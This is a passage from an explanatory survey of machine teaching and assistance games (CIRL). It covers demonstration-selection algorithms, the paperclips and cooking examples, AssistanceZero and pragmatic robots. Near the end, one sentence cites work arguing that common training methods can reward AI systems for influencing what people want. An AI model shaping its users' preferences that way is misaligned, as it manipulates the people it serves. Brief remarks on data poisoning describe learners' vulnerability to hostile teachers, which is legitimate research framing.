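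Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on two small maps, with three weights for the robot to learn on each. On the first map, the agent had to reach a star by crossing light and dark ground. Both kinds of ground carried the same penalty in task 1, but dark ground carried a larger one in task 2. On the second map, the agent could choose between a star and a diamond. They were equally valuable in task 3, but the diamond was worth more in task 4.

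In task 2, the algorithm chose a single trip that started where a long route over light ground was only just better than a short cut over dark ground. Like the detour of 36.5 centimetres, this trip shows roughly how far the agent should go to avoid dark ground. In task 3, the algorithm started its trips near the midpoint between the star and the diamond. One trip wasn't enough, since a person who walks to the star might be doing so to avoid the diamond.

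The researchers also trained the robot on demonstrations with random starting points. It needed about 16 times as many of these to do as well as it had with the chosen ones in the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two. All the demonstrations, chosen or random, followed the optimal policy, so the whole gain came from the choice of starting points. A person can therefore give an instructive demonstration without doing the task any less well, although they may have to go somewhere they wouldn't otherwise have gone.

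Random starting points are only a rough substitute for watching someone's daily life. Someone who starts from the same place every morning would probably teach the robot less than random trips would, while someone whose work involves many close decisions might teach it more. The factors of 16 and 8 come from only two maps, so they show that the choice of situation can matter a great deal, but they are not a general ratio for comparing watching with teaching.

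### How well people choose

Cakmak and Lopes then asked 80 people, recruited online, to choose the demonstrations themselves. When a participant clicked on a square, the computer drew the optimal trip from there, so participants only chose where to start and couldn't make mistakes along the way. Each person taught one of the four tasks. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also received a short explanation of what makes a path informative: it should show the different kinds of terrain and start where the alternatives are also good, because a robot learns little from seeing an obviously bad route avoided. All participants knew that whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples would win $4.

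The table shows how many people in each group of ten gave an optimal lesson, and what share of the possible weights the average lesson did not rule out.

| Task | Optimal lessons without advice | Optimal lessons with advice | Weights left open without advice | Weights left open with advice | Weights left open by the algorithm's lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: equal ground | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
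| 2: dark ground costs more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| 3: equal prizes | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| 4: diamond worth more | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Only 5 of the 40 people without advice gave an optimal lesson, even though they were trying to be informative and had money at stake. With advice, 17 of 40 did. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large, though the evidence for each task separately is weaker. According to the paper's table, the reduction in uncertainty was statistically significant only in task 2, although the text names task 3.

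The explanation was a few sentences long and the same for all four tasks, so this improvement required little effort. But even with advice, people fell far short of the algorithm's standard, especially in task 2, so wanting to teach is evidently not enough to get most of the benefit of teaching. Some assumed that the longest path would teach the most, while others started very close to the goal, tried to include obstacles, or stopped after too few demonstrations.

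A robot could give this kind of advice itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that a machine can describe a good lesson without knowing the answer. In the detour example, it could tell the person that if their limit were 30 centimetres, they should accept 29 and refuse 31. The person could then choose examples just below and above their real limit. Researchers are still developing ways to train human teachers, and *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) presents one for robots that learn to copy movements from camera images. It uses the smallest number of demonstrations that reliably produces good performance, then looks for the set of that size that teaches the robot best.

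### Covering every inequality

Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm has a flaw that makes its lessons look more efficient than they are. Suppose someone finds the straight route past the laptop and the way round equally good, and takes each on different days. The robot can then work out the exact laptop penalty relative to the penalty for a step. But if the algorithm has scattered random points through the possible weights, practically none of them will have exactly this laptop penalty, so the surviving share drops to zero. The algorithm then stops as if the robot had nothing left to learn, even if nobody has shown it how upright to hold the cup. Random points also measure volume poorly when there are many weights.

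Brown and Niekum avoid measuring volume altogether. Their algorithm, *set cover optimal teaching* (SCOT), instead aims to give the robot every inequality that it could have learned from the person's complete policy. It has four steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the true weights, and list the inequalities that follow from it in every state.
2. Remove any inequality that already follows from the others.
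3. Generate possible demonstrations from each starting point, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one shows.
4. Keep adding the demonstration that shows the most inequalities still missing, until none are left.

In the six-cell grid from the previous section, the person has to move in five cells, and each has three alternatives to the best action. This gives 15 inequalities, but only the two conditions on the white and grey weights are needed. The trip from the top right corner shows both, so it is a complete lesson by itself.

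Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random grids of 9 by 9 cells, with eight weights to learn. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one cell and the best move from it. After each lesson, they trained a robot with Bayesian IRL and counted the cells in which it chose a wrong action.

| How the pairs were chosen | Average number of pairs | Cells with a wrong action | Average computing time |
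|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier algorithm, 100,000 points | 5.15 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
| Earlier algorithm, 1 million points | 6.65 | 19.6% | 27 minutes |
| Earlier algorithm, 10 million points | 8.45 | 18.6% | almost 3 hours |
| At random from the optimal policy | 17.70 | 10.1% | none |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.67% | 1 second |

The number of examples means little without a measure of how well the robot performs afterwards. The earlier algorithm's lessons had at most half as many examples as SCOT's, but they were short because they were incomplete. Even after the best of them, the robot got almost a fifth of the cells wrong. The lessons also became longer as the algorithm used more points, which suggests that it had been stopping too soon.

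This doesn't invalidate the factors of 16 and 8, because Cakmak and Lopes also measured how often the robot's actions matched the true policy, and their tasks had only three weights. Their user study is more vulnerable to the problem because it scored people's lessons only by the share of possible weights they didn't rule out.

The random pairs give a fairer idea of what choosing well achieves. With almost the same number of examples, SCOT reduced wrong actions from about 10% to under 1%. Brown and Niekum didn't report how many random pairs it would take to match SCOT, so we can't calculate a factor like 16. A complete lesson can still be fairly long, since SCOT needed to show the best move in about a fifth of the 81 cells. Single trips were enough on Cakmak and Lopes's first map, but each trip had many moves.

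A teacher can also make a lesson more informative by changing the surroundings, such as by moving things on the table to make a detour longer. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends SCOT to choose among several environments as well as among demonstrations and other kinds of feedback. With the same budget, its lessons led to lower regret in new environments than lessons spread evenly. Comparisons between options narrowed down the reward most when the teacher could give as many as they liked, but demonstrations ruled out more possible rewards per example when the budget was small.

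All of these algorithms use the true reward to compute the best behaviour, which is easy on a grid of 81 cells, but nobody could list every state in Merker and colleagues' cup-carrying task. Brown and Niekum suggest using a sample of starting states in such cases, but the lesson would then be complete only for those states.

### What the teacher has to know about the learner

Short lessons work because the learner already knows a lot. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example with a robot that copies a policy without inferring a reward. The robot sees a board with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. It should pick the diamond with the most edges or, if there is a tie, the tied diamond furthest to the right. Two examples are enough to teach the rule for all 15,624 possible boards.

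The robot scores each diamond by multiplying its slot number and its number of edges by separate weights, then adding the results. In one example, two diamonds tie for the most edges and the teacher picks the one on the right, so the slot weight must be positive. In the other, the teacher picks a diamond in slot 1 over one in slot 6 that has one edge fewer, so one extra edge must be worth more than five slots, the greatest distance on the board. These two facts determine the right choice on every board, but they would be useless to a robot that couldn't count edges. Before giving any demonstrations, Haug and colleagues' teacher would repeatedly teach such a robot whichever missing feature reduces the teaching risk most.

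The teacher also has to know how the robot turns examples into an estimate. Suppose a robot is learning one weight, whose true value is 2, from one example in which the feature equals 1. If the robot just fits the example, the teacher can give the correct answer, 2. But many learning methods pull estimates towards zero so that a small amount of data doesn't change them too much. With one such method, *ridge regression*, and a shrinkage setting of 0.5, the robot would learn 1.33 from that answer. Zhu and colleagues show that the teacher can correct for this by exaggerating. Here, an answer of 3 would lead the robot to learn 2. If the teacher wrongly assumes that the robot shrinks its estimates, the robot will learn 3.

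Goldman and Kearns's definition avoids this problem because it requires a lesson that works for any learner whose conclusions fit the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that many modern learners use optimisation to pick one possibility that fits the examples, rather than keeping track of every such possibility. It therefore works out separate teaching dimensions for ridge regression and other common methods. Lessons designed for one method can be shorter, but they are less reliable for a different learner.

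If the teacher knows that the robot uses ridge regression but doesn't know the setting, no finite number of examples is certain to teach the exact weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher could test the robot between examples and work out the setting from its answers. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about robots whose own constraints limit how closely they can follow a demonstration. A teacher who doesn't know the constraints and gets no feedback generally can't do better than one who ignores them. The paper proposes teaching in rounds, where the teacher watches what the robot does after each demonstration and adapts the next one.

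### Teaching a learner whose method is unknown

*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) tested how much worse a teacher does without knowing the learner's method. The learner drove a simulated car along lanes with obstacles such as stones, grass, other cars and pedestrians. It updated its reward weights after each demonstration using a version of maximum-entropy IRL. It could already avoid cars and stones, but had to learn to avoid grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of a carpool lane.

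The researchers compared three artificial teachers. The fully informed teacher knew the learner's current weights and update rule and picked the demonstration that would move those weights closest to a target. The black-box teacher knew the true reward but not the learner's method. It watched the learner drive, then gave a demonstration in the lane where the learner's total reward differed most from its own. The third teacher picked demonstrations at random.

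In the main test, the learner improved much faster with the black-box teacher than with random demonstrations, and nearly as fast as with the fully informed one. In the reserved lane, it did even better with the black-box teacher, because that teacher focused on what the learner was doing worst. So a teacher may not need to know how a robot learns, as long as it can see what the robot has learned so far.

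The number of demonstrations leaves out the work of testing the learner. After every five demonstrations, the black-box teacher had the learner drive five times from each starting point. With one starting point in each of 40 lanes, that makes 200 test drives each time. This is easy in a simulator, but a person with a real robot could run only a small fraction of those tests and would have a much rougher idea of what the robot had learned.

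The black-box teacher can also fail badly. In another test, the teacher liked using the reserved lane, but not when police were present. The learner gave each feature a separate weight, so it couldn't represent a penalty that applied only when two features occurred together. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating in the lane with police because the learner did worst there, but the learner made no progress. Across all the lanes, it did worse than a learner given random demonstrations, which covered things it could learn. When the researchers gave the learner a reward function that could combine features, the black-box teacher was again much faster. A person could likewise keep correcting a mistake that the robot can't learn to avoid, since a robot that can't represent a preference may look much like one that needs more practice.

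### One lesson for several robots

A company teaching many customers' robots, or a person with two different robots at home, can't always give them all the same lesson, even knowing exactly how each robot works, as Lopes and Melo (2019) show in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*. Two robots can share a complete lesson only if the same policy is best for both under the true reward. If one robot can steer safely through a narrow gap beside a laptop and another would probably knock the laptop over, the best route is different for each. Demonstrating either route would mislead one robot about what the person wants, because each robot assumes that the action it sees would also be best for itself.

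Lopes and Melo illustrate this with a model of brushing teeth, in which one learner can't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. The learners lost an average of 4% of the achievable value when both received the lesson designed for one of them, and 50% when both received the lesson designed for the other. Separate lessons taught both learners correctly but required more demonstrations. Their algorithm gives shared demonstrations wherever the learners should act alike and separate ones elsewhere. It was as accurate as separate lessons and required 11% less teaching. The reduction was 30% in randomly generated tasks, but there was none in a model of addition where the learners needed completely different methods, or when one learner cared much more about immediate rewards than the other.

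### Fewer examples, less protection

A robot that learns from a few well-chosen examples is also easier to mislead. If a person misjudges their limit and gives two examples around 47 centimetres instead of 37, the robot will be confident in an estimate that is 10 centimetres too high, and nothing in the lesson will reveal the mistake. A robot that watched 200 ordinary choices would take far longer to reach an estimate, but it would see the person refuse many detours between 37 and 47 centimetres, so a single bad example would stand out.

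The same mathematics describes deliberate attacks. Zhu and colleagues treat *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants training examples to change what a system learns, as machine teaching with a malicious teacher. Kamalaruban and colleagues warn, based on their own results, that if a helpful teacher can steer a learner so quickly, the learner is also likely to be vulnerable to a hostile teacher.

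## A game in which teaching pays for both sides

Machine teaching aims only at the shortest effective lesson, but a person at home also wants the coffee made. If the most instructive way to carry a cup takes ten minutes, the lesson may not be worth giving, especially to a robot that will carry only a few cups. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues weigh teaching against getting the task done by treating the person and the robot as players in a game with one shared score. They named this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though later papers mostly call it an *assistance game*.

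### The rules

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world |
| A^H and A^R | The actions available to the person (H) and to the robot (R) |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Θ | The possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the person's own |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward that both players receive |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know |
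| γ | The discount factor |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀, and only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so the robot can't find out what the person likes by looking at the rewards.

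A solution is a pair of policies, π^H for the person and π^R for the robot, that together maximise the expected total

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

This total includes no bonus for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach because the robot's later actions count towards the person's reward, and those actions depend on what the robot believes about θ. An action that earns the person 1 point less now is still better if it leads the robot to earn 10 more points later. The robot has a reason to learn because it scores only by doing what the person wants. It may do better by waiting to see what the person does than by acting on a guess.

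In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues published an earlier model in which a robot also helped a person whose goal it couldn't see. But that model treated the person as part of the environment, so the person never chose an action for its effect on the robot.

The incentive to teach honestly depends on the teacher and the robot sharing the same reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. If two housemates share one pot, and one slightly prefers tea while the other much prefers coffee, the tea drinker could get their way by acting as if they couldn't stand coffee. People have less reason to mislead the robot if doing so means making worse choices during the demonstration, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far this discourages them. When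 the robot serves only one person, there are no competing preferences to override, and misleading the robot lowers that person's own reward.

### Paperclips and staples

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The person and the robot each move once. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

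The robot gets no more information after the person's move, so its best policy is to act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible. It can make 90 paperclips, worth 90θ, 90 staples, worth 90(1 − θ), or 50 of each, worth 50 whatever θ is. It should therefore make 90 staples if that average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

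Suppose the robot expects an expert demonstration, in which the person makes two of the item they prefer, however slight the preference, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. The table shows what happens if θ is 0.49, so that the person very slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
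| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | θ is above 0.5 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

After seeing the person make two staples, the robot can't tell a slight preference from a strong one, so it acts as if θ were 0.25. The person can prevent this by making one of each. That choice lowers the immediate reward by 0.02 but raises the total by 4.08.

The same comparison shows when one of each is the best choice. It always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Two staples lead to 92(1 − θ), and two paperclips lead to 92θ. So the person should make one of each when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which means

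41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92,

or roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

If the robot learns that the person chooses this way, it has no reason to change its policy. When the person chooses one of each, the robot now knows that θ is in this interval, but θ still averages 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each. When the person chooses two staples, the robot now knows that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the best response. Neither player can do better by changing alone, so the pair of policies is an *equilibrium*.

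The interval covers only 11% of the possible values of θ, and outside it the person acts just as an expert would. Averaged over all values, teaching raises the total from 69 to 69.27. The gain is tiny, but even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the total only to 69.28, so teaching makes up for nearly all of the loss caused by the robot's ignorance. Teaching helps less when the robot makes fewer items, because a misunderstanding then does less damage. If the robot made a hundredth as many, the interval would shrink to between about 0.48 and 0.52.

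Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove a theorem about expert demonstrations. If π^E is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π, there are games in which

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

Even when the robot responds as well as possible to expert demonstrations, giving one may not be the person's best response to that robot. The theorem only shows that such games exist. In the office-supplies game, a person with θ = 0.3 should still give an expert demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly. This prediction is about real people, but the theorem assumes a person who calculates perfectly.

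### Choosing an instructive trip

With three possible moves for each player, it is easy to check every combination. For a robot that moves around a grid and has to learn several weights, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximate rule. The person chooses the trip τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward of the trip, whose feature totals are φ(τ). The second is a penalty for being unrepresentative, which grows as those totals move away from φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ. The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences across features. η sets how much the penalty matters. If η is zero, the person gives an expert demonstration.

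For example, suppose one place on the map is worth 1 point per step and another 0.9. If we ignore walking time, an expert with ten steps would spend them all at the better place and earn 10 points. Suppose the robot expects a noisily rational person with these preferences to average six steps at the better place and four at the other. A trip with that split earns 9.6 points and has no penalty. The expert's trip has a penalty of (4² + 4²)η, or 32η, so the split trip scores higher whenever η is above 0.0125. The split trip also shows the robot that both places are good and that one is slightly better, while the expert's trip would reveal almost nothing about the second place.

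Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated grid with either 3 or 10 features, each measuring how close the robot was to a particular point. Both players knew where these points were. The person steered the robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone, using weights it had estimated by maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers compared expert and instructive demonstrations on 500 random sets of weights.

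In the illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, and the robot learned where that spot was but little else. The instructive trip visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the true reward function. Over the whole experiment, instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and brought the inferred reward closer to the true one on both measures of closeness (F above 962 and p below 0.0001 in every case). The F statistic compares the effect of the demonstrations with random variation, so the advantage was extremely consistent, but F doesn't measure how large it was. On the two measures of closeness, the advantage was greater with 3 features than with 10, probably because three weights are easier to convey in one trip.

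Both kinds of demonstration lasted equally long, so the experiment measured how much the robot learned from one trip, not how many trips it needed. The "human" was simulated with the formula above, using the exact θ and the robot's exact learning method, and the researchers had tuned η in advance. The result therefore shows how much a well-informed teacher could gain.

A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the person to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expects purely random behaviour learns nothing from any trip. If it expects perfection, many different weights predict the same best trip, which is the same problem as at the laptop table. If it expects some mistakes, different weights predict different mixtures of trips, so the person can choose a trip that fits one mixture better than the others.

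### What it costs to find the best pair of policies

Games in which two cooperating players have different information can be extremely hard to solve. For the general class that includes assistance games, the running time of known algorithms can grow doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

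The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players can see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a list of instructions covering every possible value of θ, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. The coordinator only needs to track the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ.

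The remaining difficulty is the number of possible lists. If the person has |A^H| actions and there are |Θ| possible preferences, the coordinator has |A^H|^|Θ| lists to choose from and can pair each with any of the robot's |A^R| actions. With 4 actions for each player, there are 4,096 combinations at every step for 5 recipes and more than 4 million for 10.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the lists. When an algorithm evaluates a plan for the robot, the plan already specifies what the robot will do after each of the person's possible actions. Since the person knows θ, the algorithm can work out their best action directly for each θ. If σ is a plan in which the robot takes action a^R now and follows plan v(a^H) after the person's action a^H, its value in state s is

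α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over a^H of Σ_s′ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) α_v(a^H)(s′).

Here s includes both θ and the state of the world. The algorithm now needs to consider only |A^R| actions at each step, and it still finds the best pair of policies. The researchers timed it on a game in which a person and a robot cook together with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
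| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified method can also account for people who make mistakes, by replacing the assumption that a person always takes the best action with any rule that assigns each action a probability based on its value, including the noisily rational rule.

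### Cooking with signals

The faster method let Malik and colleagues study teaching in larger games. In one version, a sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, while soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each player prepares one portion or waits. They score a point if the person gets the right dish.

The robot begins with meat, which both dishes need. A person who ignores the robot might begin with bread, which both dishes also need, so the robot would still not know which dish they wanted. In the best pair of policies, someone who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and someone who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would make no sense for a person cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup. Two portions of bread at the next step then finish the sandwich. In games with three ingredients, the best pair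 always made the right dish, but a robot using standard IRL with a person who ignored it failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also varied the behaviour of the simulated person and the robot's assumptions about it separately. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish this often:

| The person | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
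|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches with some noise | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, makes no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, with some noise | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behavior mattered much more than the robot's expectations. Teaching also made mistakes less harmful. Noise reduced the average success rate from 94% to 91% when the person taught, and from 70% to 41% when they didn't.

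### An assistant for building houses

The cooking games had at most a handful of goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10^400, based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of a house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The pair gains a point for every correct action and loses one for every incorrect action.

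The game was too large to find a pair of best responses, so Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of how people build and then looked for the best assistant for that model. Assistants trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, hardly helped the simulated person, and even the best one built only 7% of the house. Early in training, an assistant places most blocks wrongly and loses points for it, so it soon learned to build almost nothing.

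AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. The system then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions and chooses the most promising, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block actions from 200 to 158.

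The choice of human model strongly affected how helpful the assistant was. Models based on the assumption that people simply maximise reward, including one close to noisy rationality, predicted real people's actions poorly and built much faster than people do. Assistants trained with these models were the least helpful. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded building houses in 18 sessions, with a human helper in half of the sessions. With this model, AssistanceZero reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241.

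Sixteen people then tried the system. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-based assistant, and with an experienced human player. None of the helpers could see the plan. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-based assistant 1.7 and the human player 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p below 0.05). Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the rest itself.

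This is good evidence that an assistant based on an assistance game can save real people work on a task with a vast number of possible goals, but it is weaker evidence about teaching. The study had no condition in which the assistant learned only by watching, so it doesn't show how much people's corrections sped up the assistant's learning. Unlike the person in the 2016 game, the simulated person in training didn't calculate what the assistant would conclude from each action, and taught only as much as the recorded people had.

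### Games that remain too hard

Exact solutions are still impractical to compute for most assistance games, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class for which they are easy to compute. In its example, a person and a robot have two blocks left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side, which is right for either shape. If the robot initially gave the side-only shape a probability of b and assumes that the person is just building, this action can raise the probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). From 20%, it rises to 33%, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape.

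In the solution to the game, someone who wanted a block on top would place that one first. The order doesn't affect the finished shape, so the person can signal this way without losing any reward, and a first block at the side now shows that they don't want one on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best pair of policies whenever each goal has a distinctive action that the person can take without losing any reward. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. But the proof assumes perfectly rational players, and it doesn't cover cases like the paperclips, where the person gives up some reward to be understood.

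*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games in general, in a version where the pair plays many short rounds. It gives efficient algorithms that guarantee close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false. Many individual games may still be much easier than the worst case.

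When people state their goals in ordinary language, an algorithm can't list all the possible meanings. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest a few things the user might mean, then looks one step ahead to decide whether to ask a question or act. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

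### What the game takes for granted

The person in an assistance game knows θ from the start, but real people often find out what they like by trying things, such as different ways of arranging a desk. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models someone who repeatedly asks for one of several options without knowing how good each one is. The robot sees the requests and decides which option the person gets, but only the person sees the reward.

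If the robot assumes that the person already knows what they want, it may just supply whatever they have requested most often. The pair can then get stuck forever on a worse option because the better one gave a poor result the first time. A robot that allows for the person's learning would make sure they tried every option. The person's method of learning matters too, and as with the paperclips, the person who does best alone isn't necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after every success and switches after every failure does badly alone, because they keep abandoning good options. But when every result is either a success or a failure, a suitable robot can infer each result from the person's next request and do as well as the best possible learner.

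The game also assumes that θ never changes. If people's preferences change, "the person's reward" could mean what they want now or what they will want next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods, which assume fixed preferences, can reward systems for influencing what people want or for preventing it from changing. An assistance game excludes this possibility by definition, since the robot can change only its beliefs about θ, not θ itself. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preference change every round, but on a schedule fixed before play begins, so the robot can't influence it either. They prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when the changes can depend on earlier play.

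The hardest assumption to meet in practice may be coordination. The best pair of policies is the one the two players could choose if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such an agreement. This hardly matters in the office-supplies game, because the person can start teaching without any agreement and a robot that expects an expert will still respond correctly. It matters more in the cooking game, where waiting means "sandwich" only to a robot that understands why the person didn't prepare tomatoes. In Malik and colleagues' simulations, even perfect teaching worked just 75% of the time when the robot expected a noisy non-teacher.

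The rules also allow the players to use an arbitrary code, which Goldman and Kearns excluded from their definition of teaching. If tapping the table carried no penalty, the best pair of policies could give each number of taps a meaning and settle θ at once. A robot in a stranger's kitchen couldn't do this, because the two would have no agreed code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if the players share a code in advance, their shortfall against the 63% benchmark grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T. Without one, the researchers' algorithms guarantee only that it grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall would be 100 points with a code and up to 1,000 without one. Nobody knows yet whether players without a code could match the lower figure. These guarantees require an assistant that sees the reward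 after every round, which the robot in the 2016 game doesn't.

A simpler way to coordinate is to tell people what kind of robot they have. Malik and colleagues tried this in a small pilot study with 12 people, who each cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers described one robot as a student that expected teaching and the other as an observer that would learn by watching. Across all the games, pairs with the student robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08). They did clearly better in games with five possible recipes, the most in the study, and 10 of the 12 people preferred the student. Yet many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, even with the observer.

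## Robots that read behaviour as teaching

A robot that knows it has a teacher can also learn from what the teacher doesn't do. Suppose a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. Someone just going somewhere might take the pavement anyway, so the robot learns little. But a teacher who was happy for the robot to walk on the grass would have walked across it to show this. If the robot knows that the person is teaching, it can conclude that the grass is off limits.

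*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses this example to compare a *literal robot*, which assumes that the person is just doing the task, with a *pragmatic robot*, which assumes that the person is teaching. Suppose both robots start with a 50% belief that the grass is off limits, and that a person who isn't teaching picks either route equally often when both are fine. For the literal robot, a trip along the pavement is then twice as likely if the grass is off limits, so its belief rises to 67%. Each further trip along the pavement doubles the odds, and its belief passes 99% after seven trips. If teachers always cross the grass when they can, the pragmatic robot's belief passes 99% after one trip.

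The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. If someone looks at three apples and says that some are red, listeners conclude that not all are, because a speaker who saw three red apples would have said "all". *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats this kind of listening and a robot's reading of a demonstration as the same mathematical problem.

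### From doing the task to reading a lesson

The pragmatic robot's reasoning has four steps, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac lay out as a chain:

1. A person doing the task chooses actions for their own value, perhaps with some mistakes.
2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching this person, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. A person teaching the literal robot predicts what it would conclude and do after each action, and prefers the actions that lead to the best result.
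4. A pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching this teacher, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The two robots do the same calculation with different estimates of how likely each action is. In the grass example, the literal robot is certain that the grass is fine after seeing someone cross it, but only 33% sure after seeing someone take the pavement. In one simple model of teaching described by Milli and Dragan, the teacher chooses each action with a probability proportional to the robot's resulting belief in the truth. A teacher who wants to show that the grass is fine will then cross it three times out of four. The pragmatic robot assumes that people teach this way, so after seeing someone take the pavement, it is 80% sure that the grass is off limits.

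Nothing forces the reasoning to stop there. A person could teach the pragmatic robot, and a further robot could expect that.

| What the robot assumes about the person | Chance that they take the pavement if the grass is fine | Robot's belief that the grass is off limits after one pavement trip |
|---|---|---|
| Just walking somewhere | 50% | 67% |
| Teaching a literal robot | 25% | 80% |
| Teaching a pragmatic robot | 17% | 86% |
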